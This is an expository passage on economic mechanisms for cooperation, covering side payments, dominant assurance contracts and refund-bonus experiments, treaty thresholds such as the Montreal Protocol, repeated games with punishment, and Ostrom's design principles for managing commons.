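If the players know each other's payoffs, they may not need a designer, because they can pay each other to cooperate. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 0 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator −2. If each makes a binding promise to pay the other slightly more than 1 for cooperating, cooperation becomes the best choice for both. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each player gets 0.

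Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie had already shown that such promises can backfire, and Geffner and colleagues give a simple example. Dana and Eli drive towards each other. If Dana swerves and Eli goes straight, Dana gets 1 and Eli gets 2, which is the highest total. If Dana goes straight and Eli swerves, Dana gets 2 and Eli gets 0. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. Dana promises to pay Eli 20 if Dana swerves and Eli goes straight. Swerving when Eli goes straight would then leave Dana with −19, which is worse than −10, so Dana will go straight whatever Eli does, and Eli swerves. Dana gets 2 without having to pay, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

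A new procedure from 2025 removes this danger. Players make binding public promises in small, capped steps, and each further step needs unanimous consent. If anybody refuses, they play the game with the promises made so far. Suppose Dana and Eli each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0; if their choices differ, each gets −2; and if both choose B, Dana gets 10 and Eli gets −3. In a single round of promises, Dana would offer Eli only enough to make B worth choosing, which leaves Eli with about −2, worse off than with no deal. Under the stepwise procedure with a cap of 1, Dana can promise in each of six rounds to pay Eli 1 more if both choose B, until that outcome is worth 4 to Dana and 3 to Eli. If Dana stops early, both fall back on A, which remains an equilibrium because no single promise is large enough to disrupt it. Geffner and colleagues prove that, starting from almost any Nash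 equilibrium, the procedure can support every division of the largest total payoff that leaves all players better off.

They show that such an equilibrium exists, but not that players will find it. They suggest a default, such as an equal split, for players who cannot agree. The promises must also be enforceable.

Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, bring back a regulator, who may only move money between the players. Payments must sum to zero, and no player may end up worse off than at the starting equilibrium. They show how to find the best state attainable under both limits and how to design taxes and subsidies that steer players there as they keep adjusting to one another. This does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the regulator already knows the payoff functions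 and does not have to elicit private values.

A regulator who wants the largest total can reach it even if payments must sum to zero and no player may end up worse off, because a larger total can always be divided so that everyone gains. Yan and colleagues found that giving one player priority can leave nobody better off, including that player. Suppose three firms earn 10 each, and the regulator favours one so strongly that the regulator's preferred state would push the total below 30. Compensating the others would then be impossible, so the regulator has to stop where the total is exactly 30. Since no firm may fall below 10, each ends with the 10 it started with.

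## Pledges that bind only if enough others join

The Clarke–Groves rules can show whether a project is worth its cost, but they need an authority that can tax people who object to the result. An organiser without that power can use an *assurance contract*, asking for pledges and collecting them only if the total reaches a threshold. Most crowdfunding for public goods works this way. A campaign sets a target and a deadline, and donors keep their money if the pledges fall short.

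### Fear of waste and the temptation to free ride

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood, where a lower dike is useless. Someone who helps while the others stay at home loses 100 in wasted effort. If the others do build the dike, that person ends with 900 by helping or 950 by staying at home. So people may stay away because they expect too few others to help, or because they expect the dike to be built without them. Even if nobody in the town would knowingly free ride, people who don't know this about their neighbours may stay at home to avoid wasting their effort.

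The mayor can remove the fear that help will be wasted by starting work only if enough helpers turn up. Helpers then lose nothing if too few come, but anyone who expects enough others to come still gains 50 by staying at home. Starting only if everyone agrees to help removes that temptation too.

A unanimity rule can fail even when everyone would gain from the project. Suppose a good costs 100 and ten people each value it at 15. An organiser asks each of them to pledge 12 and goes ahead only if all ten do. Each person gains 3 if the project goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. All ten pledging is a Nash equilibrium, but so is every combination in which two or more people refuse, because none of them can rescue the project alone. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, 1,014 are equilibria, and only one of those produces the good. If pledging also takes a little trouble, such as a walk to the town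 hall, only two equilibria remain: everybody pledges or nobody does. Anyone who expects the project to fail will then not pledge, and a single refusal is enough to stop it.

### Paying people when the project fails

Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* adds a bonus for pledgers if too few people join. In the example, the organiser promises to return each pledger's money plus 1 if anybody refuses.

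| What the other nine do | Result of pledging | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All pledge | 15 − 12 = 3 | 0 |
| At least one refuses | 1 | 0 |

Pledging is better in both rows, so it is a dominant strategy, and ten pledges are now the only equilibrium. If everyone sees this, the organiser never has to pay the bonus. Tabarrok compares the bonus to a guarantee of bank deposits, which prevents the runs that would make the guarantee expensive. The organiser must still be able to pay, because a single refusal would cost the organiser 9.

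The organiser collects 120 and keeps 20. The contract would also let the organiser ask for 14.99 each and keep nearly all of the gain, though Tabarrok expects rival organisers to push the price down towards 10. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok presents the mechanism as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson, who concluded in 1954 that no decentralised pricing system could set the right level of collective goods. The 1998 paper is more modest, dealing with how to get people to pay for a good whose best size is already known and leaving aside how to find out what people want.

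### When fewer pledges are enough

If a project needs every pledge, any one person can stop it. Suppose it needs only nine pledges of 12, which still cover the cost. A person who expects all nine others to pledge now gets 15 by refusing and 3 by pledging, so pledging is no longer dominant. In each equilibrium where no one randomises, nine people pledge and one benefits without paying. The group still gets the good, and expecting failure no longer leads to failure, because anyone who expects it will pledge to get the bonus.

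If the ten have no way to decide who rides free and all follow the same strategy, in equilibrium each pledges with a probability of about 79%, and at least nine pledge only 35% of the time. Without the bonus, the figures are 69% and 14%. The bonus therefore more than doubles the chance of success, but the organiser loses about 0.7 on average.

Excluding people who don't pledge, where possible, solves the free-rider problem. If only pledgers may cross a bridge, those who refuse get nothing from it, so pledging is the dominant strategy whatever the threshold.

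### When the organiser does not know the values

Suppose again that all ten must pledge, but each has a one-in-twenty chance of valuing the good at 10 instead of 15. Anyone with the lower value will refuse to pay 12, so all ten pledge only 60% of the time. Yet the good is worth more than its cost unless all ten have the lower value. With a threshold of nine, the project could go ahead despite one refusal, but people would again be tempted to free ride.

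In Tabarrok's general solution, people pledge if their value is above some cutoff. The organiser sets the threshold close to the expected number of pledges to maximise the chance that each pledge is decisive. With 100 people whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best contract requires 50 pledges and succeeds about half the time. If the values cluster tightly around 0.5, the organiser can require all 100 pledges. Tabarrok puts the chance of success there above 99%, but the stated cutoff of 0.243 and a standard deviation of one-twelfth give about 90%.

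These contracts also raise little money when people's values for the good are uncertain. In the evenly spread example the good is worth about 50 to the whole group, yet Tabarrok's profit formula gives the organiser only about 2, even if the good costs nothing to make. This profit grows with the square root of the group's size, so a group a hundred times larger yields only ten times as much. A LessWrong post, *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, concludes that the contracts can't raise a lot of money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some floor. The bonus doesn't cause the low revenue, since *Refund bonuses and revenue equivalence* (Lattimer and Zubrickas, 2023) shows that with imperfect information it leaves a developer's expected revenue unchanged.

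### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Most experiments have tested a version in which people choose how much to pledge and the bonus is a percentage of the pledge. Zubrickas (2014) had shown in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* that competition for the bonus brings pledges up to the target in equilibrium. Cason and Zubrickas (2017) reported the first experiment in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*. Everyone pledged at once, and the experiment varied the size of the bonus, the size of the group and what people knew. People responded to the bonus as predicted, but with systematic deviations. According to *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts*, the bonuses generally did not improve significantly on plain refunds, though there were exceptions in some settings and periods.

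The evidence is stronger where people could see pledges accumulate. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put students in groups of ten. Each student had a private value between 20 and 100 for a project that needed 300 in pledges. The group had two minutes to pledge, and everyone saw the running total. Students could pledge as often as they liked but could not withdraw. Two projects with different bonus rules always competed for their money. When a project failed, everyone got a refund, and some rules added a 20% bonus.

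| Bonus | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average bonus cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 | 0 |
| 20% on any pledge | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 | 21 |
| 20% on first-minute pledges only | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 | 13 |

Campaigns succeeded more often with either bonus than with plain refunds. The difference in success rate between the two bonuses could be due to chance, but the early bonus clearly cost less. If an organiser's costs were 273 out of the 300 raised, the early bonus would return an average of 16.4 per campaign, compared with 15.4 for plain refunds and 3.1 for the bonus on any pledge.

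Timing seems to explain the difference. When every pledge earned a bonus, people held back, and the typical campaign didn't get close enough to the target for one person to complete it until 10 seconds before the deadline. With the early bonus, it got that close after about 58 seconds. Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly rarely recovered, as one would expect if many donors are conditional cooperators who take a slow start as a sign of free riding. Five other designs, including fixed sums and bonuses for the first five donors, succeeded between 48% and 63% of the time.

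Every project in this experiment was worth funding, so the results can't show whether bonuses would also draw money to bad projects. Funding rates fell over the rounds, as more students waited until the last few seconds.

Li, Chen and Liu, in *Assurance payments on the coordination of threshold public goods provision*, also report that groups succeeded more often and contributed more with assurance payments than with plain refunds. In the newest experiment, by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, owners decide whether to sell a buyer assets that are worth more together, and an owner who holds out can earn more than one who sells. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), by the second half of the sessions the buyer reached the threshold nearly twice as often with the bonus as without it.

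### Refund bonuses in the field

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In the best trial, in Rhode Island in 2014, researchers posted 2,000 letters asking residents to help pay farmers to delay mowing a hayfield so that bobolinks, a declining songbird, could nest there. Some letters promised that if the campaign failed, anyone who had pledged at least a set minimum would get a refund plus $20 or $40. Protecting one field cost about $5,000. The researchers expected to need about 125 donors and got 66, who gave $4,377. *Supporting Private Provision* reports that the bonus made no significant difference to how many people gave. With so few donors, the trial could have missed a small or moderate effect.

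A few people have also made real offers, without a comparison group. In *Dominant assurance contract experiment 2*, Panickssery describes promising to write a book review if ten people each sent $20, and to send $25 back to each person if fewer did. Nine people paid, so Panickssery lost $45. Mowzer, who later launched a platform for such contracts, asked for $629 and received $2,172.67. People who join such offers are often curious about the mechanism, so neither result is strong evidence about ordinary donors.

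### Treaties as assurance contracts

No court can reliably enforce states' pledges to each other, but many treaties take effect only once enough states have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that thin the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. This threshold protected the first states to ratify from having to make cuts alone. Once it was sure to be met, it gave the remaining states no reason to join, since they would benefit from a thicker ozone layer either way.

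In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett analysed treaties that are *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The four-person token game shows how this condition limits membership. Suppose the players are four countries, and those that sign a treaty put in all their tokens whenever that makes the members better off as a group. With three members, each member gets 24 and the outsider gets 44. If one member left, the remaining two would get only 16 each if they kept contributing, so they would stop and everyone would get 20. Each member therefore stays. The outsider would drop from 44 to 32 by joining, so it stays out.

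If each token paid everyone 0.6 instead of 0.4, the treaty would stop at two members, because two would gain by contributing even if no one else did. Barrett concluded more generally that self-enforcing treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation has little to add.

### What the Montreal trade measures did

Every member of the United Nations had nonetheless joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), credits the treaty's trade measures, which required members to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them, from non-members.

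In the token game, suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each broken trading link costs both sides 5 tokens. If the other three countries are members, the fourth gets 29 outside (44 − 15) and 32 inside, so it joins. Two members alone would contribute nothing, so suppose they would not restrict trade either. A third country then gets 20 outside and 19 inside (24 − 5), so it stays out unless it expects the fourth to follow. Full membership is therefore stable, but a small treaty does not grow one country at a time. An entry threshold of three solves this because ratifying commits a country to nothing until three have ratified, and those three know that the fourth will then join, leaving everyone with 32. It is also an equilibrium for no country to ratify, as under a plain assurance contract.

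A trade ban also hurts members, so outsiders may doubt that members will apply it. Barrett argues that members have their own reason to enforce the ban, because CFC production could otherwise move to countries outside the treaty and undo the members' cuts.

The rival explanation is that CFCs were cheap to replace. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. Acting alone would have cost the same and brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion. On these figures the group was what Olson called privileged, because the United States had reason to pay for its own cuts whatever the others did. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), argued that countries seemed to be following their own interests in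 the late 1980s, since many cut further than the treaty yet required. Industry also had an interest in a ban on CFCs, which would create a market for substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes in about five years if the market rewarded them.

Cheap substitutes explain the early cuts by rich countries better than they explain why poorer countries joined. For many poorer countries, the benefit of a thicker ozone layer was small compared with the cost of new equipment. They got a ten-year grace period, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for that money. The trade measures, the fund and falling prices for substitutes all encouraged countries to join at about the same time, so the effect of each can't be measured precisely. Barrett's argument is most convincing for exporters such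 as South Korea, which joined in 1992 and stood to lose markets by staying out.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had a threshold but no trade measures. It could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia held out until 2004, by which time the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty. Replacing fossil fuels was also far more expensive than replacing CFCs, so we cannot tell from Kyoto's troubles whether the Montreal Protocol succeeded because of its trade measures or because CFCs were cheaper to replace.

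## Repeated dealings, monitoring and sanctions

Canada faced no penalty when it left the Kyoto Protocol, and there was no authority above the members to impose one. Many groups without such an authority still hold together, because their members expect to deal with one another again and some of them take the trouble to punish cheats.

### The token game with no last round

Suppose the four players of the token game meet every week, with no known last meeting. They agree that each will put in all 20 tokens every week, and that if anyone ever puts in less, all four will keep their tokens from then on. Game theorists call this plan a *grim trigger*. A player who sticks to it gets 32 tokens a week. A player who breaks it by keeping all 20 gets 44 that week, which is 12 more, but only 20 in every later week, which is 12 less.

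The choice depends on how much weight a player gives to a payoff one week away, compared with the same payoff now. Call this weight *δ*. It is below 1 if the player is impatient or if the group may break up. A player who values next week's token at 95% of today's, in a group with a 90% chance of meeting again, has a weight of about 0.86. The later losses are worth 12 × (*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …), or 12 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which matches the one-off gain of 12 when *δ* is 0.5. So cooperation holds if *δ* is at least

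(44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5,

which is the gain from cheating divided by the gap between the cheat's payoff and the payoff after cooperation ends. The threat is credible, because once the others keep their tokens, a player who contributes alone gets 8 instead of 20.

This is one case of the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it before anybody published it. Bayer (2019) cites James Friedman's 1971 version. If the players put enough weight on the future, the threat of returning to the one-shot equilibrium can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give every player more than that equilibrium does. In the token game, that means any feasible payoffs above 20 each.

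The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't predict it, because it allows many other outcomes. Three players could put in 20 tokens each while the fourth puts in nothing, so that the three get 24 and the fourth gets 44. If the other contributors would stop as soon as one did, a contributor who stopped would gain 12 once and then lose 4 a week, so this arrangement is an equilibrium at any weight of 0.75 or more. All four could also put in a single token each and get 20.6. And if nobody expects anybody to contribute, contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every weight.

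What players expect of each other therefore matters a great deal, because in the repeated token game a player does best to contribute if the others will contribute and retaliate, and to keep everything if they won't. Ye and colleagues model social norms as similar games, in which people gain by doing what their neighbours do, and note that a population can stay with a worse norm because whoever switches first loses out. They also assume that people choose whatever benefits them most at the moment, given what others are doing now. For such people *δ* is zero, so the threat of losing future cooperation has no effect.

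### Mistakes, numbers and a known last round

Grim triggers cope badly with errors. Suppose each contribution has a 10% chance of being recorded as nothing. Even if all four players contribute every week, the records will be correct only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the first false entry, which comes after about three weeks on average, ends cooperation for good. The weight each player needs rises from 0.5 to 0.76, because cooperation may collapse next week whatever the player does now, which makes protecting it less worthwhile.

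The players could instead suspend contributions for two weeks after each violation and then start again. This threat still deters cheating at weights of about 0.62 or more, provided the records are accurate. But the group loses 96 tokens in each suspension, and false entries would trigger suspensions repeatedly.

Mistakes are more frequent in larger groups. If each member has a 1% chance of slipping up in any round, a group of four goes about 25 rounds before the first slip, and a group of forty about three. Size alone does not weaken the threat of losing cooperation. If every token still pays 0.4 to each member, forty players need a weight of only 0.04, because each would lose 300 a round if cooperation collapsed. However, members of a large group have more trouble seeing who did what.

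In theory, a known last round is worse for cooperation. Players in the last round have no later cooperation to protect, so they all keep their tokens. Since they will do this whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to contribute in the round before either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Bayer points to a 1985 result by Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna that long games with a fixed end can still sustain early cooperation if the one-shot game has several equilibria, because players can threaten to end on a worse one. The token game has only one equilibrium, so players cannot make that threat.

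Real players do better than that argument predicts, but withdrawing cooperation is still a clumsy penalty because it hurts everyone in the group, including those who contributed. Between two people, it hurts only the other person, but a group of four needs some way to single out the free rider.

### Paying to punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play the token game with the same numbers as here. Everyone knew the game would last ten rounds. In one version, players saw what each group member had contributed, without knowing anyone's identity, and could then assign up to ten penalty points to each of the others. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. The punisher paid 1 token to assign one point, rising steeply to 30 for ten. Some students stayed in the same group throughout.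 The computer reshuffled the others after every round, so they had almost no chance of meeting the same people again.

A player who cares only about money will never pay to punish in the last round, so by the backward argument nobody should punish or contribute at all. These are the average contributions, out of 20:

| | All ten rounds, no punishment | All ten rounds, punishment possible | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment possible |
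|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round, 82.5% of the people in fixed groups with punishment contributed all 20 tokens. Players punished roughly in proportion to the offence. In the fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which took away two-thirds of that person's earnings for the round. When fixed groups punished someone who had given less than 20 tokens, that person gave more in the next round 89% of the time. Contributions also jumped as soon as Fehr and Gächter introduced the option to punish, before anyone had used it, so players seem to have expected punishment.

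The researchers attribute the punishment to anger. When 33 other people imagined meeting a free rider whose fellow group members had been generous, they rated their anger at 5.7 out of 7 on average. Players can't have punished only to gain from the same people's later cooperation, because they also punished when groups were reshuffled, and even in a further test in which no two players could meet twice.

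In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that couldn't. Those with fixed membership were ahead by the fourth round and finished about 20% ahead. Those whose members were reshuffled took nine rounds to get ahead and finished about 10% ahead.

### Do groups earn back the cost?

Ten rounds may be too few to show whether punishment benefits a group. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton put 207 people into fixed groups of three. Each group played either 10 or 50 rounds and knew the number in advance. Each token in the pot paid 0.5 to every member, and a member could spend 1 token to take 3 from another. Yong's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (2008) reports that the option to punish raised contributions by 3.6 tokens a round in the short game but cut earnings by 4.7. In the long game it raised contributions by 9.6 and earnings by about 3. The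 University of Nottingham's *The benefits of punishment* (2008) explains that people in the long game rarely had to impose penalties because the possibility of one was enough to sustain contributions. Groups that knew they had 50 rounds gave more and punished less from the start. Earnings fell sharply in the last round.

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, ran a similar 50-round game with 339 students, who could contribute either everything or nothing. In half the versions, the records had the 10% error rate described above, so a real contribution sometimes showed up as none. The table gives average earnings per round, after subtracting the costs of punishing and being punished.

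| | No punishment | 1 token takes away 3 | 1 token takes away 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| One contribution in ten goes unrecorded | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

With accurate records, the standard penalty added less than 1 token a round to earnings, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the long-run gain that Gächter's team found is not dependable. When records contained errors, people who had contributed but were punished anyway were less likely to contribute in the next round, and punishment continued until the end. Ambrus and Greiner conclude that the standard penalty reduces earnings when records are noisy, although in their simplest test the drop from 22.0 to 19.1 could also be due to chance. With the harsher penalty, earnings were roughly the same as with no penalty.

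Pairs of players may be better off without paying to punish each other. In *Winners don't punish*, 104 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing how long each pairing would last, and could pay to reduce the other player's earnings instead of defecting. The highest earners punished least, probably because a player in a pair can already target a cheat by defecting in return.

### Punishing people who contribute

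In the experiments described so far, most of the punishment fell on free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same token game with 1,120 students in sixteen cities. Each group stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token spent on punishing took 3 from the person punished. Students in every city punished people who gave less than they did. In some cities they also punished people who gave as much as they did or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call *antisocial punishment*. In Muscat and Athens, the two cities with the most antisocial punishment, the option to punish did not raise contributions.

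| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When students could not punish one another, those in Melbourne contributed less than students in any other city. When they could, Melbourne's contributions nearly tripled. Across the sixteen cities, contributions tended to be lower where antisocial punishment was more common (rank correlation −0.90). Punishment raised contributions at least somewhat reliably in eleven cities and had no clear effect in the other five.

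Revenge is the most likely motive for punishing generous contributors. In the combined data from all the cities, people who had just been penalised punished generous contributors more in the next round, presumably guessing that those contributors had punished them. Some may have wanted to raise contributions that only matched their own. Herrmann and colleagues also compared the cities with national survey data and found more antisocial punishment where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. Because students don't represent a whole country and the study covered only sixteen cities, I trust the finding that peer punishment can fail more than the explanation for where it fails. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which peer punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when players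 have more ways to punish.

### Why punishing is a collective good too

Suppose one member spends 3 tokens on fining a free rider, who then puts 5 more tokens into the pot each round. Every member gets 2 more per round. After one round the punisher is 1 token down and the bystanders are each 2 up. After two rounds the punisher is 1 up and the bystanders are each 4 up. Each member wants the free rider fined but would prefer that someone else paid for it. In Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups the punisher got nothing back, because the reformed free rider had moved to another group.

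Members could fine those who fail to punish, but someone has to bear the burden of that too. This can work in principle if the game repeats forever, because players can treat a failure to punish like any other offence. In practice, groups seem to rely on anger, on making punishment less of a burden, or on paying someone to do it.

Sanctions also work better when the members choose the system themselves. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports experiments in which groups of eight drew on a *common-pool resource*, such as a fishery or a pasture, where what one person takes is no longer there for the rest. Holding back is equivalent to contributing. Each group kept the same members, who did not know how many rounds there would be. Groups with plenty to invest got 21% of the largest possible net gain when they could neither talk nor fine each other. When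 the experimenters let them fine each other but not talk, they got 37%, or 9% after deducting the fines and the cost of imposing them. Groups that could talk repeatedly but not fine anyone got 73%. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines got 93%, or 90% after costs. The groups that opted for fines may have been more determined to cooperate in the first place, but the gap between 90% and 9% is very large.

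### Three Japanese villages

Elinor Ostrom looked for the same thing outside the laboratory. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations, some for centuries, with others that had failed, and drew out eight *design principles*. One of her cases, based on research by the political scientist Margaret McKean, is the mountain land that the villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka held in common.

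The villages settled *who could use the land*. Rights belonged to households, and a family needed the village's permission to split in two and get a second share. The villages also *fitted the rules to the land and the work*. They closed the mountain until an opening day to give the plants time to grow. To gather winter fodder, each household sent one adult on the appointed day to a zone that rotated from year to year, and all started cutting when the temple bell rang. They tied the dried grass into equal bundles and drew lots for them. Each household owed labour, such as help with the yearly burning, and paid a fine if it stayed away without a good excuse. *The users made the rules* in a village assembly of household heads.

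The villages hired "detectives" who patrolled the commons in pairs on horseback every day, looking for anyone there without permission. In some villages this was a high-status job for a young man, and in others all the eligible men took turns. One village had no detectives and let anyone report a violation.

Part of the detectives' pay came from the offenders. For an occasional minor breach, a detective could demand some cash or saké and keep it without telling anyone else. As sanctions escalated, the village could confiscate the illegal harvest and hold the offender's tools and horse until the offender paid a fine. Fines rose with the seriousness of the offence, the offender's record and any reluctance to make amends. The worst offenders faced ostracism and, in the end, banishment.

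One former detective remembered catching thirty people on the closed mountain at once, some of them heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetables, which would have died before the opening day the headman had set. The detective could not realistically banish so many villagers, and they had a good reason for trespassing, so they made a donation to the village school instead.

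A grim trigger would have ended cooperation that day. Under a graduated scale, a mistake or an emergency brings only a small penalty, while someone who cheats repeatedly faces a larger one each time. Punishing is also less risky, since a small fine gives the offender less reason for revenge. This is in slight tension with Ambrus and Greiner's finding that harsh penalties did better than standard ones when records were poor. But a detective who finds someone cutting grass on a closed mountain has far better evidence than a record with a 10% error rate, and can listen to an explanation.

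Under the remaining principles, users need a cheap, local way to settle conflicts, and the government has to leave them free to make their own rules. In large systems, small groups need to belong to larger ones, as when farmers on one branch of a canal form a unit within the association for the whole canal.

### Who monitors the monitor?

A detective paid from fines has a reason to look for offenders, but also a reason to invent offences or take bribes. A detective on a fixed wage has little reason to look for offenders at all. In the Japanese villages, the detectives came from households that needed the grass themselves, and their neighbours could notice if it disappeared.

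Some groups don't need to hire a guard because people can watch each other as they work. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water a whole block of neighbouring fields before moving on to the next, so those waiting can see anyone who takes water out of turn. Employees at Continental Airlines watched each other in the same way when everyone's bonus depended on punctual flights.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes two forests in the hills of Nepal. In Jylachitti, the users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber. The comparison suggests that it helps when users pay and supervise the guards themselves, but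 the municipality in Dhulikhel had also banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected, which would be hard for any guard to enforce.

The wider evidence supports this. Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and identified 77 separate cases, which they coded as successes or failures where the evidence allowed. The table shows how often some of the conditions were present among the successes and among the failures.

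| Condition | Successes with it | Successes without it | Failures with it | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Monitors are present | 32 | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Sanctions are graduated | 13 | 4 | 7 | 12 |

Ten of the failures had monitors, but only one is known to have had monitors who were users or answered to users. The evidence for graduated sanctions, which get much attention in accounts of Ostrom's work, is weaker, since seven failures had them and four successes didn't.

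### Where the principles fit poorly

Each of the eight principles had at least twice as many cases supporting it as contradicting it. But Cox and colleagues relied on each author's account of a case, and many accounts did not cover several of the principles. A researcher who knows that a forest is thriving may be more likely to describe its rules as clear.

Poor conditions can also lead to monitoring. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India and found guards more often where the forest was in worse condition. They concluded that villagers hired guards because the forest was already in poor condition. If that is common, a simple comparison of places with and without monitoring will understate the effect of monitoring.

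Fixed boundaries suit some users badly. Herders in the African Sahel follow the rain, and groups negotiate access as they go and jointly manage overlapping zones. Formal sanctions may also be unnecessary where people already depend on each other in many ways. Villagers in Zimbabwe's Nkayi District preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement over water instead of imposing penalties. Nearly all the harsh criticism in the 91 studies came from theoretical studies, though, while the empirical ones were mostly supportive.

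Cox and colleagues looked only at resources that communities manage, so whether the principles would work at a larger scale is still an open question. The users of a national fishery or the atmosphere are strangers to one another, and local patrols can't monitor them.

Contact with outside markets is the problem with the best evidence behind it. A study of 48 irrigation systems in southern India found less cooperation where farmers had closer links to towns and markets. In Papua New Guinea, communities near markets were more likely to have overfished their most valuable species. The token game suggests why. A player who cheats falls back on 20 a round once cooperation collapses. If that player can earn 26 elsewhere instead, the weight they must put on future rounds for cooperation to last rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the outside job pays 32 or more, no weight is high enough.

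## Paying a team for its joint result

The Japanese detectives could fine a trespasser because they caught people in the act. But whoever pays for work often sees only the finished result. They can't observe effort, so they can't pay for it directly, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. In a team, nobody can tell from a poor result whose effort was missing either. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that a team cannot solve this by changing how it divides what it produces.

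### Four partners who share what they make

Four partners each choose how much effort to put in. Their output is worth the sum of their efforts, and an effort of *e* costs that partner *e*²/2. At any level *e*, a little more effort costs *e* per unit and adds 1 per unit to output, so the group does best when everyone puts in an effort of 1. Output is then 4 and the total cost is 2, which leaves a surplus of 2, or 0.5 each.

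Suppose the partners split the output equally. A partner who works a little harder bears all the extra cost but gets only a quarter of the extra output, so each stops at an effort of 0.25, whatever the others do. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to 0.875, or about 0.22 each. Adding partners increases the waste. With *n* equal partners, each puts in 1/*n*, so forty partners also produce 1 in total, when they could have produced 40.

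Unequal shares don't help. Each partner's effort equals that partner's share, and the shares add up to 1, so output is still 1. If one partner takes everything, that partner puts in an effort of 1, the others put in nothing, and the surplus is only 0.5.

### Why no division of the output works

Under Holmstrom's theorem, no rule that shares out exactly what the team produces, however complicated, makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, works through the proof, starting with a shortcut that almost proves the result. For partners to choose the efficient effort, each one's pay has to rise by 1 whenever output rises by 1. Four partners would therefore need 4 in total, but there is only 1 to share.

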